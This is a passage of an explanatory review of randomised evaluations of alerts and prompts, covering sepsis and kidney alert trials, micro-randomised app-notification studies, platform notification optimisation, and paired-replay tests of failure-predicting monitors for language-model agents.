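*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a trial of pager messages to clinicians whose patients were at risk of not getting the recommended sepsis care within three hours. The system generated a reminder for 1,377 patients and sent it for 670 of them. Clinicians ordered all the recommended care for 29.6% of those patients and 21.1% of the rest, but the death rates were almost equal, at 8.4% and 8.3%. A trial of this size could easily miss a change of two percentage points in the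 death rate in either direction.

*Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, by Kijpaisalratana and Saoraya, describes a Thai trial that also found faster treatment. Taj and colleagues report that 68.4% of 256 patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour on shifts with the new alert, compared with 60.1% of 318 on other shifts. The median wait was 46 minutes with the new alert and 50 minutes on the other shifts. But the other shifts had an older, rule-based alert, so the trial did not compare an alert with no alert. It also analysed only patients who had sepsis, so it left out anyone given antibiotics because of a false alarm.

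*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these trials. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without alerts and switches to them at a randomly chosen time. Forty-five wards in five Saudi hospitals took part between October 2019 and July 2021. The system flagged patients with at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Until a ward switched, the system ran there without showing alerts to staff.

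Of the 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days on wards with visible alerts and 3.1% on wards without, according to Critical Care Reviews. After adjustment, the alerts lowered the risk of death by 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The benefit therefore depends entirely on the adjustment. In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician objects to this reliance on adjustment and to the choice of outcome, which counts patients who left hospital alive as survivors even if they died at home a week later.

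The comparison clearly needed some adjustment, because most patients without visible alerts came early in the trial and most with them came later, during the pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of those without. Since the group with alerts was sicker, equal death rates could well mean that the alerts helped. It is harder to know whether the model adjusted by the right amount.

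The adjusted result implies one death avoided for every 206 patients on a ward with alerts. Only about 15% of those patients triggered an alert, so if the whole benefit came from them, the alerts prevented about three deaths per hundred flagged patients. Yet only about eight more per hundred flagged patients got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and about nine more per hundred got new antibiotics during their stay. The benefit is remarkably large for such a modest change in treatment, unless closer observation by nurses accounted for much of it.

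The trial also found higher adjusted odds of other harms with the alerts: 20% higher for starting dialysis, 24% for an emergency resuscitation call, and 30% for an intestinal infection that often follows antibiotics. The same model produced the fall in deaths, so any doubt about the adjustment applies equally to that fall and to the rise in dialysis.

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* describes another stepped-wedge trial, in which four emergency departments in turn switched on a machine-learning warning for children at high risk of septic shock. About 39% of the children received prompt treatment whether or not staff could see the warning. Kosmidis and colleagues also report no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics.

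The best evidence that an AI warning can save lives comes from a Taiwanese trial by Lin and colleagues (2024), which Taj and colleagues describe. The trial randomised 15,965 patients individually. A model read each patient's electrocardiogram and warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The benefit occurred mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose rate of death was 31% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). Taj and colleagues treat this as a limitation, but a real effect should appear mainly in these patients, because they are the ones the system warned about. The result for non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial is much weaker evidence of a real effect, because nothing about the alert singled those hospitals out in advance.

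A similar Taiwanese trial by Tsai and colleagues (2025) used tracings to find patients whose hearts pumped weakly. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with alerts and 1.1% without, but deaths within 30 days were about the same. Taj and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers changed the definition of the main outcome and updated its registration after collecting the data.

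SEPTIC, a trial of sepsis alerts, could help show who should receive them. According to Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for inpatients*, the computer assigns 12,284 patients to an alert for the nurse, an alert for the prescribing clinician, both or neither. The trial excludes patients for whom staff have already begun or ordered sepsis treatment, so it won't count alerts for sepsis that clinicians have already acted on.

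### When the action is contacting a person

All of these alerts go to clinicians. A trial that Simon and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2022 instead randomized whether to contact the patients themselves. Health systems identified adult outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. Some were offered extra care management, others were offered online training in skills for coping with distress, and the rest continued with their usual care. People offered the online training harmed themselves more often than those in usual care.

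The trial compared people by what they were offered, including those who ignored the invitation. This is the right comparison for a decision about whether to act, because a system controls whether it makes an offer but not whether anyone accepts it. If the increase wasn't due to chance, the offer must have led to self-harm in some people who would otherwise have avoided it. Care management showed no clear increase, so the result doesn't imply that all outreach is dangerous.

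Without a control group, the harm would have been almost impossible to detect. People who report suicidal thoughts are already at higher risk of self-harm, so anyone reading the records of those contacted would have expected some self-harm and could not have told how much of it the offer caused.

### How many cases it takes to see rare harm

Suppose that 1.0% of flagged patients have a serious complication without an alert and 1.5% have one with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

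cases per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. Here that gives 16 × 0.0125 × 0.9875 / 0.005² = 7,900 cases per group, or 15,800 alerts in all. The 2021 kidney trial had about 3,000 patients per group, so it would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting such a harm.

The number of cases needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. Distinguishing a complication rate of 1.0% from one of 1.25% takes about 28,500 cases per group. Analysing everyone on the ward, not just flagged patients, also shrinks the difference. If one patient in ten triggers an alert and the rest also have a 1.0% complication rate, a difference of 0.5 percentage points among flagged patients becomes 0.05 points across all patients, and the trial needs about 650,000 patients per group. Randomising by ward or hospital usually raises the number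 further, because patients in the same place tend to have similar outcomes.

A company whose assistant sends millions of messages could collect 15,800 cases quickly, but it would have difficulty finding out what happened to the people who got no message.

### Is it right to withhold a warning?

Neither kidney trial asked patients for consent. Researchers can't invite a patient into the control group without revealing the kidney injury, and a patient who knows about it will probably tell the doctor. In *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (BMJ, 2021), Wilson lists the conditions for a waiver of consent: the study must be unworkable with consent, respect patients' rights and welfare, and carry no more than minimal risk.

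Patients in the control group get the same care as they would in a hospital that had never installed the alert, and their clinicians can still read the blood test. Withholding a warning that the computer has already produced can still seem wrong, as it would be for a doctor to notice an injury and say nothing. The usual defence is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better. That uncertainty exists for kidney alerts. Two large trials found no clear overall benefit, and at the two non-teaching hospitals the control group did better.

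The ethics board in the 2021 trial worried more about delivering the alert than withholding it. According to Coons, the board discussed whether an inexperienced doctor might respond badly to an alert, but concluded that showing clinicians facts already in the chart posed minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues later wrote that this assumption proved incorrect. In the BMJ essay, however, Wilson allows that the extra deaths could be due to chance.

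Safety monitoring couldn't have caught the problem early. The trial had a rule for stopping if the alerts seemed harmful, but the only formal interim analysis took place before the non-teaching hospitals had enrolled anyone. Afterwards the researchers and the board agreed that new trials would check safety at the teaching hospitals before any others joined, and again after they joined. The 2023 trial was planned this way, but the board refused the second stage.

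That refusal kept patients out of an experiment, but they could still be exposed to the alert. Wilson points out in the BMJ essay that a hospital can use such an alert on all its patients with no real oversight, yet may be unable to study it rigorously. If a hospital already uses the alert for every patient, a trial would halve the number exposed to any harm the alert does. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite both kidney trials to argue that hospitals should test new warning models in randomised trials before adopting them widely.

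Equipoise is much harder to claim when a patient seems to be dying, an effective treatment exists and nobody else is likely to notice in time. In less extreme cases, a hospital could withhold fewer alerts by running a larger trial. To distinguish a 1.0% harm rate from a 1.5% rate, a trial that withholds half of its alerts would need to withhold about 7,900 out of 15,800. A trial that withholds one in ten would need to withhold only about 4,400, but out of nearly 44,000.

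## Randomising each prompt within one person's day

Withholding a hospital alert is risky, but little is lost if a phone doesn't suggest a walk at lunchtime. Researchers can therefore randomise such prompts one at a time, often hundreds of times for the same person, in what they call a micro-randomised trial. They can compare each person's prompted and unprompted moments, so a few dozen people can be enough to estimate a prompt's average effect.

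### How HeartSteps worked

Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain the design using HeartSteps, a phone app that encouraged inactive adults to walk more. Each participant chose the times of five daily decision points, when the app would either send a suggestion or not, giving 210 per person over 42 days. The team had first considered a decision point every minute, but chose five a day because earlier data showed that people's step counts varied most around their commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and the end of dinner.

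At each point, the app checked whether the person was available. It stayed silent if its sensors suggested that they were driving, walking or had just finished a walk, or if they had muted it for a few hours. Otherwise it sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. Half the suggestions were for a walk of two to five minutes and half for a minute or two of movement. A wristband counted steps over the next 30 minutes. Five minutes would have been too short for people to act on the suggestion, and an hour would have included too much unrelated walking.

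The team wanted people to see about two suggestions a day. In a pilot, about one a day went unseen because the phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the average number sent to three a day. The trial therefore measures the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not the person reads it.

As with a log replay, the data can't show what a suggestion would do in situations where the app never sent one, such as when someone seemed to be driving. The method therefore works only for low-stakes prompts, which are safe to send or withhold at random.

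### Prompting now or staying silent now

The trial estimates the causal excursion effect, which is the difference between prompting and not prompting at this moment, averaged over the prompts the trial has already sent. Write Y(past, 1) for the steps a person would take after a prompt now, given their past prompts, and Y(past, 0) for the steps they would take after silence. Then

excursion effect = average of Y(past, 1) − Y(past, 0), over moments when the person is available

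If the chance of a prompt is always the same, the estimate is simply the average after prompts minus the average after silence. If it varies, each moment needs an inverse propensity weight, as in a log replay:

estimated effect = weighted average after prompts − weighted average after silence

Suppose an app prompts more often in the evening, when people walk less, and that a prompt always adds 40 steps.

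| | Chance of a prompt | Prompted moments | Steps after a prompt | Silent moments | Steps after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.2 | 20 | 440 | 80 | 400 |
| Evening | 0.8 | 80 | 140 | 20 | 100 |

The plain averages are 200 steps after a prompt and 340 after no prompt, which makes prompts appear to reduce walking. The weighted averages are 290 and 250, which correctly show that prompts increase walking by 40 steps.

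Qian and colleagues recommend a version called weighted and centred least squares. It also predicts each step count from earlier data, such as the steps in the previous half hour, which removes some of the noise. A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the researchers set the chance of each prompt themselves.

### A large effect that faded

Among 37 HeartSteps participants, a suggestion raised the step count over the next 30 minutes by about 14% (95% confidence interval −1% to 31%). That is about 35 extra steps, or less than half a minute of walking, on top of an average of 253.

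The effect declined steeply during the study, which the average does not show. A suggestion raised the count by about 66% on the first day but only 16% midway through. The analysis assumed that the effect changed along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If continued, that line would reach zero effect around day 29 and −21% on the last day, though this may only mean that a straight line fits the final weeks badly.

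The suggestions may have become less effective because people had seen so many of them, because the novelty of the whole app had faded, or both. The trial can't separate these explanations because it randomised the suggestions but not how long people had been in the study.

The effect also depends on how often the trial prompts people. Qian and colleagues compare one prompt every other day with four a day. People on the busier schedule may have stopped paying attention, so one more prompt would have almost no effect on them. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) therefore treats the effect as a guide to whether a designer should prompt more or less often than the trial did in a given situation. That advice holds only for the near-term outcome.

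### Prompts that help today and do harm next week

Suppose that an app sends n prompts a week and that, once people are used to it, each prompt adds 0.30 − 0.03n walks.

| Prompts per week | Extra walks per prompt | Extra walks per week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

A micro-randomised trial that averaged seven prompts a week would find that each prompt adds 0.09 walks. A designer who saw only that figure might send nine a week and lose more than half the benefit. Sending five would produce more walks with fewer interruptions.

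The trial misses this because a prompt on Monday gets credit for Monday's walk but no blame for the weaker response the following week. That loss appears only as a smaller effect of the later prompts. (Hospital alarm fatigue escapes a review of single alarms in the same way.)

If a prompt annoys someone into muting the app, the analysis leaves out that loss, because muted moments don't count as available. If 30 of 100 people mute the app in the first week, the effect measured in week four describes only the 70 who tolerated it. An evaluator should therefore report, as a separate outcome, how many people remain available.

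One partial remedy is to measure the outcome over a longer period, for example by comparing the week after a prompt with the week after a silence. But in HeartSteps that week would contain about 20 other suggestions, so the effect of any single one would be hard to detect. The frequency of suggestions also varies little in the trial. With 35 decision points a week and a probability of 0.6, nearly everyone who was always available would get between 15 and 27 suggestions, so the data can't show what would happen with five.

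To find that out, researchers can randomise the frequency itself. BariFit, a 120-day trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery, did this with the daily step goals it sent by text message. At the start, it randomly assigned each participant either to get a goal every day or to have about one day off a week. The outcome was the average daily step count over the whole study, so it reflected any decline in the goals' effect over time. The trial also randomised activity suggestions five times a day, which shows that the two methods can be combined, although randomising each person only once gives much less data per participant.

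Researchers could also assign people to different prompt frequencies for a month and then give everyone the same schedule for a week. If those who had more prompts during the month respond less in that week, the earlier prompts must have caused the difference, unless it arose by chance.

The HeartSteps team has since reduced the frequency. According to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), the team's ADAPT trial for cardiac patients randomises suggestions twice a day with probability 0.5, for about three months. That averages one suggestion a day, compared with three in the original study. An earlier follow-up ran for a year, but *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes it as a single-arm trial. A year of data can show in detail how the response to suggestions changes, but without a comparison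 group it can't show whether people would have walked just as much with no suggestions.

### Drink Less and its never-notified group

In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) studied 349 users of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. At 8 pm every evening for 30 days, each user had a randomised 60% chance of getting a message that encouraged them to use the app, for example to fill in their drinking diary.

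Users opened the app within an hour on about 13% of evenings with a message and 4% of evenings without one. After adjustment, a message made opening the app 3.5 times as likely (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 4.3).

Evaluators can estimate the share of needless messages from how often users opened the app on silent evenings, but the estimate depends on the time allowed. If the aim is for the user to open the app within an hour, about 4% of messages were needless. If the aim is for the user to open it within 24 hours, 28% were needless, and the benefit of sending a message falls from nine percentage points to just under seven.

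By the limits derived earlier, these percentages also imply that a message put someone off opening the app on between 0% and 4% of evenings within the hour, and between 0% and 28% over the day. Randomising the same person 30 times doesn't remove this uncertainty, because each evening happens only once, either with the message or without it.

The trial had two other groups, one that got a message every day at 11 am and one that never got any. Bell and colleagues counted users as disengaged after seven days without opening the app.

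| | Daily message | Random evening messages | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users analysed | 120 | 349 | 97 |
| Median days before disengaging | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Disengaged by day 23 | 69% | 66% | 73% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance (P = 0.42). Bell and colleagues had hoped to recruit 2,000 users but got 598. A simple 95% confidence interval for the daily message runs from 16 percentage points fewer disengaged users to 8 points more, so the message could have kept many people engaged or driven some away. They also couldn't tell whether a message made the next evening's message less effective. They estimated that it multiplied the next message's effect by 0.95, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.37.

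Opening the app is also a doubtful measure of success, because users may stop opening it once they have cut down their drinking and no longer need it, or may tap every message and still drink as much as before. Bell and colleagues judged the diary entries too unreliable to measure drinking.

A much larger trial shows that notifications can increase use of an app without detectably changing behaviour. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, studied 287 people with high blood pressure at 187,517 decision points over six months. Notifications about food nearly doubled use of the app in the next hour but didn't detectably change how many lower-salt foods people chose over the next day. Notifications about exercise left the next hour's step count almost unchanged (a ratio of 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.04).

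### What notification systems optimise

Social networks face the same problem on a much larger scale. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter decided whether to send notifications to people's phones. A user can't open a notification that Twitter never sent, so if the only aim is to get that notification opened, sending it is always at least as good as not sending it. By that measure no notification is needless, even if the user was about to open Twitter anyway.

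O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to maximise openings over time:

value = y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + …

Here y₀ is 1 if the user opens the current notification and 0 if not, y₁ and y₂ are the same for the next two, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future openings count. Suppose a notification has a 2% chance of being opened, and ignoring it lowers the chance of opening each of the next 20 by 0.2 percentage points. With γ close to 1, the expected future loss is 0.98 × 20 × 0.002, or about 0.04 openings. That is about twice the expected gain of 0.02, so Twitter should not send the notification.

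To estimate the future loss, they measured how users' opening rates changed after a run of opened or ignored notifications. Their logs were badly suited to this because the old system had mostly sent everything it could, up to a daily limit, and had not recorded its decisions to send nothing. Comparing each user with their own usual rate removed fixed differences between people, but a user might still have ignored a run of notifications because they were busy that week rather than because the notifications had worn them out.

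The better evidence comes from an experiment that randomly assigned users to the old or new system. The new system sent fewer notifications, users opened a higher share of them, and overall use of Twitter stayed the same. So if the goal was to keep people using Twitter, the notifications that the new system cut were on balance unnecessary.

According to Meta (2022), Instagram's engineers sent or dropped individual notifications at random, then used the results to predict how much a given notification would add compared with sending nothing. Instagram could then send only the most valuable ones. This method avoids the problem with counting openings, which scores silence as zero by definition. It can still miss wearing-out if the outcome covers only a short period. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) belongs to a line of work that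 optimises whole sequences of notifications instead.

A platform can check for long-term harm with a holdout group, a small share of users who get no notifications, or far fewer, for months. It would need about 38,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 61% in the share of people still using the service. That is easy for a large platform but impossible for most health researchers. Ideally the holdout group would be new users, because people who have had notifications for years may have formed habits that persist after the notifications stop.

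### When a language model writes the prompts

Several recent trials use language models to write the messages, but most test which message is best, not whether to send one. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a 28-day study of exercise messages, the system picked one of five ways of generating each message with equal probability, and participants rated how helpful the message was. Sending nothing was not one of the options, so even the best-performing method could have been worse than no message.

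The most recent of these trials, *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), lasted five weeks and involved 233 university residents in Beijing. It compared messages written by a language model with two conventional kinds of nudge, all meant to save electricity and hot water. Its outcome is better than a rating because meters record use whether or not anybody sends a message. But comparing one nudge with another can't show what would have happened without any.

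A language model can also decide whether to send a message. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) analysed such decisions and found that the odds of sending were about five-sixths lower if the person was ill or had already exercised that day. The paper takes this as a sign that the model responded sensibly to people's situations. But the odds differed even more between versions of the model. They were less than a hundredth as high with a fine-tuned version as with the baseline, so at most one of the two can have been right about how often people needed a message.

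Sensible-looking decisions aren't evidence that the messages help. To test whether they do, researchers could withhold some of the model's messages at random, as the hospital trials did with alerts. To look for missed actions as well, researchers could occasionally send a message when the model had chosen not to.

### Measuring the nuisance

A step count can't show whether a prompt irritated somebody. Neither can a rating of the prompt's helpfulness, because the person has nothing to rate when no prompt was sent. The evaluator needs a question the person can answer whether or not a prompt was sent, such as "How are you feeling right now?"

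*Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day trial in which 373 adults had an equal chance each day of getting one of six types of mental health tip or no tip. Three hours later, everyone got a text message with a request to rate their mood from 1 to 9. No type of tip raised the average rating by more than about 0.05 points. The confidence intervals also make it unlikely that any type lowered mood by more than about 0.1 points on average.

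The paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its summary that afternoon messages worked better. People's mood ratings were generally higher later in the day, and two types of tip were less effective in the late afternoon.

These participants were one part of a trial of 1,121 people, which also had a group that got no tips and another whose tips an algorithm personalised. Across the whole trial, symptoms of depression fell by 25% and anxiety by 24%, but the three groups didn't differ significantly. Without the group that got no tips, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the tips.

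The mood ratings still miss some of the direct harm. Someone annoyed at noon may have forgotten about it by three, and the most irritated people may not answer. The mood question is also an interruption, and everybody got it daily, so the trial measured the effect of adding a tip to a day that already included an unrequested message.

Researchers could reduce that burden by asking for ratings at only a random tenth of decision points, soon after the app has either sent a prompt or not. In a trial the size of HeartSteps, 37 people would answer 21 questions each. If their ratings varied as much as those in the mood trial and were independent of one another, this would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.4 points on the nine-point scale. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many answers.

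## Running a software agent twice from the same state

A software agent can come close to going through the same situation both with and without an interruption, which a person can't do. The agent's situation consists of the conversation so far and the state of the programs and files it works with, and engineers can often save both. They can then run two copies from that saved state and interrupt only one. Comparing how the two runs end shows which of the four kinds of case it was, so engineers can count rescues and outcome harms directly.

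### An accurate monitor that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without their failure-predicting monitor, whose AUROC was 0.94. The tasks came from HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources; GAIA, which has general assistant tasks such as web research; and ALFWorld, a simulated home where the agent does chores by typing commands. Three agents, each built on a different language model, had at most 15 steps per task, and the monitor could intervene up to three times.

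The monitor can respond by undoing a step or by adding a warning. The researchers tested each response with the raw failure probability and with a recalibrated one. The table gives the best of these four versions in each case.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success without the monitor | Success with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
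| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

Picking the best version after seeing the results makes the monitor look better than it is, yet even that version did not raise success outside ALFWorld. The largest gain was 2.8 points, with a one-sided P value of 0.014. Correcting for the choice among four versions would raise the P value to about 0.06, unless the reported value already includes that correction.

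In every run that failed because of the monitor, the monitor had intervened within the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the question was which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, but the monitor's intervention led it to search instead. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The MiniMax agent left 46% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered with the monitor on, compared with 3% with it off.

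The monitor's accuracy made little difference. In one test on HotPotQA, the Qwen agent succeeded 51% of the time with the monitor and 49% of the time when the researchers interrupted it at random just as often.

### When the failure rate is high enough

Running each task both ways gives a two-by-two table:

| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | Bad either way | Rescue |
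| Succeeds without it | Outcome harm | Fine either way |

Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the monitor, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when

p > d / (r + d)

If r and d are equal, for example, the monitor helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

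Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these quantities in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a monitor on. In their own pilot, on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the monitor rescued 12% of the Qwen agent's failures and disrupted 56% of its successes, so the threshold failure rate was 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89.3% of the time without the monitor, so intervening should raise its success rate by 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the four versions gained between one and three points.

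The rule only rearranges the table's numbers, so it always holds for the tasks used to calculate r and d. Applying it to new tasks makes it a forecast, and 50 tasks are few for that. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 16 rescues and 9 harms in 150 runs. A monitor that made no difference would produce a split at least that favourable about 11% of the time. A pilot of this size is better at revealing a disaster like the MiniMax agent's than at confirming a small benefit.

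The values of r and d also have to come from the same kind of task. Vasudev and colleagues' pooled counts for the GLM agent on HotPotQA and GAIA give r = 25% and d = 15%, for a threshold of 37%. The agent failed 66% of the GAIA tasks, so under the rule the monitor should be used, but every version of the monitor lowered success on GAIA. The pooled counts are also odd because they include 58 rescues and only 13 harms, yet no version beat the unmonitored agent on either set of tasks.

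### Splitting a run at the moment of decision

Vasudev and colleagues started both runs at the beginning of the task, so the two could diverge before the monitor acted. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, split each run at the point where the system had to decide. Their agent did ALFWorld chores and always chose the most probable next word, so an undisturbed run would repeat exactly.

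A quarter of the way through a run, the researchers sometimes gave the agent a description of its surroundings from two actions earlier, without changing the simulated home. After zero, one, two or four more actions, they split the run into two branches. In one, the software controlling the run made the agent look around again, and in the other the agent carried on. They checked that both branches had identical histories up to the split.

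| Agent's view of its surroundings (106 tasks each) | Rescues | Outcome harms | Change in success, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 2 | 6 | −3.8 |
| Outdated | 17 | 10 | +6.6 |

Among tasks where the agent's view was outdated, looking again turned ten successes into failures and 17 failures into successes. It is less clear whether looking again helps on average, because both confidence intervals include zero, and in another set of 100 tasks the changes were 0 and +4 points.

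To study timing, Xiao and colleagues used 93 tasks that the agent completed when nobody tampered with its view. One action after the tampering, a second look produced 15 rescues and four harms. At the same point in runs with an up-to-date view, it produced six harms and could not rescue anything, because all of those runs were going to succeed. The effect of looking again was 14.0 points better with an outdated view than with an up-to-date one when there was no delay, 18.3 points better after one action, 15.1 after two and 14.0 after four. Each task is worth about one point, so the peak is only about four tasks above the lowest values, which is weak evidence that timing matters over so short a range.

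Most of the benefit of looking again didn't come from the new description. In a separate set of tasks, a second look rescued ten, and eight of those rescues still happened when the researchers hid what the agent saw. Asking the agent to rethink its plan without looking gained only 1.5 points, compared with 13.4 for looking again. Perhaps the extra action was often enough to move the agent off a bad path. If so, another small disturbance might rescue and ruin different tasks, and exact replay shows only the effects of the disturbance tested.

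### Predicting rescues and harms in a live run

A live system has to decide before either branch has finished. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the paired runs to train a router, a small program that decides whether to make the agent look again. From the run so far, it estimates the chance that the agent's view is faulty, the chance q₀ that the task will succeed if left alone, and the chance q₁ that it will succeed after a second look. It then calculates

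rescue score = (1 − q₀) × q₁

harm score = q₀ × (1 − q₁)

The router intervenes at most once, and only if a faulty view is very likely and the rescue score is at least twice the harm score. (It also requires some minimum chance of failure.)

The researchers tested the router on 75 new tasks, running each with an up-to-date view, a view one action old, a view two actions old, and no view. Over these 300 runs, the router raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33% (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.67 to 5.67 points). It turned 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures. It did not intervene in any of the 75 runs with an up-to-date view, but its true rate of intervention in such runs could still be as high as about one in 25.

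A simpler detector, which looked only for faulty views and intervened about as often, made six rescues and did no harm. Its success rate was one point lower than the router's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On these results, the simpler detector is preferable if one harm counts as worse than two and a half missed rescues.

Xiao and colleagues warn that the harm score is not the probability of harm. If a task has a 60% chance of success when left alone and a 70% chance after a second look, the score is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If only the two success rates are known, the true probability could be anything from 0% to 30%. Multiplying them gives the right answer only if the two outcomes are independent. A model could learn to predict harm directly from the paired runs, but they contain so few actual harms that it would have little to learn from.

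Branching also shows why a good failure score can be a poor guide to action. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and tried three options: continue, hand over to an expert, or give up. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. The score was not enough to choose between those two options because it predicts only what happens if the agent continues.

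They then trained a controller on the results of the branches and tested it on 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model as the expert. The controller handed over 35% of the tasks to the expert, and 45% succeeded. A controller that relied on the failure score handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded.

### Rescues and harms that happen by chance

Counting pairs in this way attributes every difference between two runs to the intervention. Imagine an agent that succeeds at random 60% of the time, and an intervention that does nothing at all. If the two runs are independent,

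apparent rescues = 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%

apparent harms = 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%

Almost half the tasks change outcome, and an engineer who trusted the table would conclude that the intervention turns 60% of failures into successes and 40% of successes into failures.

The net effect is still correct because, on average, chance adds the same amount to both counts. The threshold rule also holds for the same reason. With r = 60% and d = 40%, the threshold is 40%, which equals this agent's failure rate, so the rule correctly implies no gain.

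This protection disappears if engineers rerun only the failures. A failed run can only fail again or succeed, so any change in outcome due to chance looks as if the intervention prevented a failure.

Such randomness is common. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that two runs of the same set-up disagreed on 221 of 4,116 results, or 5.4%. On four of the six set-ups in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, the best and worst agents differed about as much as two runs of one agent. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which is supposed to make it choose the most probable word every time, doesn't always prevent this. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a provider whose model still took different paths for the same request.

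The remedy is to run each case three times, twice without the intervention and once with it. Any differences between the two runs without the intervention must be due to chance, so they show how many apparent rescues and harms to expect from an intervention that does nothing.

Vasudev and colleagues don't report this control, but another of their results is a rough substitute. Choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised the Qwen agent's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. If neither run used the monitor, about 11% of questions went from failure to success between runs and another 11% went from success to failure. In one set of 100 questions with the monitor, the researchers counted seven rescues and 11 harms, no more than this estimate would predict from chance alone. A separate analysis found only eight questions on which two of the agent's runs disagreed, so chance may change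 fewer outcomes than the estimate suggests. Chance can't explain the MiniMax agent's losses, because those are net effects.

Subtracting the chance flips doesn't give the exact number of real rescues and harms. Suppose an intervention makes easy tasks harder and hard tasks easier:

| | Success if left alone | Success with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy tasks | 90% | 70% |
| 50 hard tasks | 30% | 50% |

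The overall success rate is 60% with or without the intervention. Comparing one run with the intervention to one without it would show about 21 rescues and 21 harms, while comparing two runs without it would show 15 changes in each direction. The excess of six in each direction shows that the intervention has an effect. But it causes ten fewer successes among the easy tasks and ten more among the hard ones, so subtracting 15 from 21 understates both effects.

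Engineers can estimate how much an intervention changes the chance of success from a given state by running both branches from that state many times. Five runs of each branch are far too few to judge a single state, because with success near 60%, the estimated difference between branches could be off by about 60 percentage points. They can be enough to estimate an average over many states. If randomness after the split decides the outcome, even unlimited runs show only the chance of success for each branch, not what would have happened to a particular run in the other branch.

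Canale and Soulis (2026) included a no-action control in *ReplayRCA*. They collected 62 failed runs of agents doing simulated office work for an online shop and asked 13 language models to fix each run by replacing one action. They then continued each run five times after the replacement and five times after repeating the agent's original action at the same step, a control they call a placebo. The best model's replacements raised success by 51 points compared with the placebo.

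They also repeated the agent's original action at randomly chosen steps. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time, although every run had originally failed. Without a control, a researcher would have counted all these successes as rescues, but the success rate was 0.6 points lower than with the placebo.

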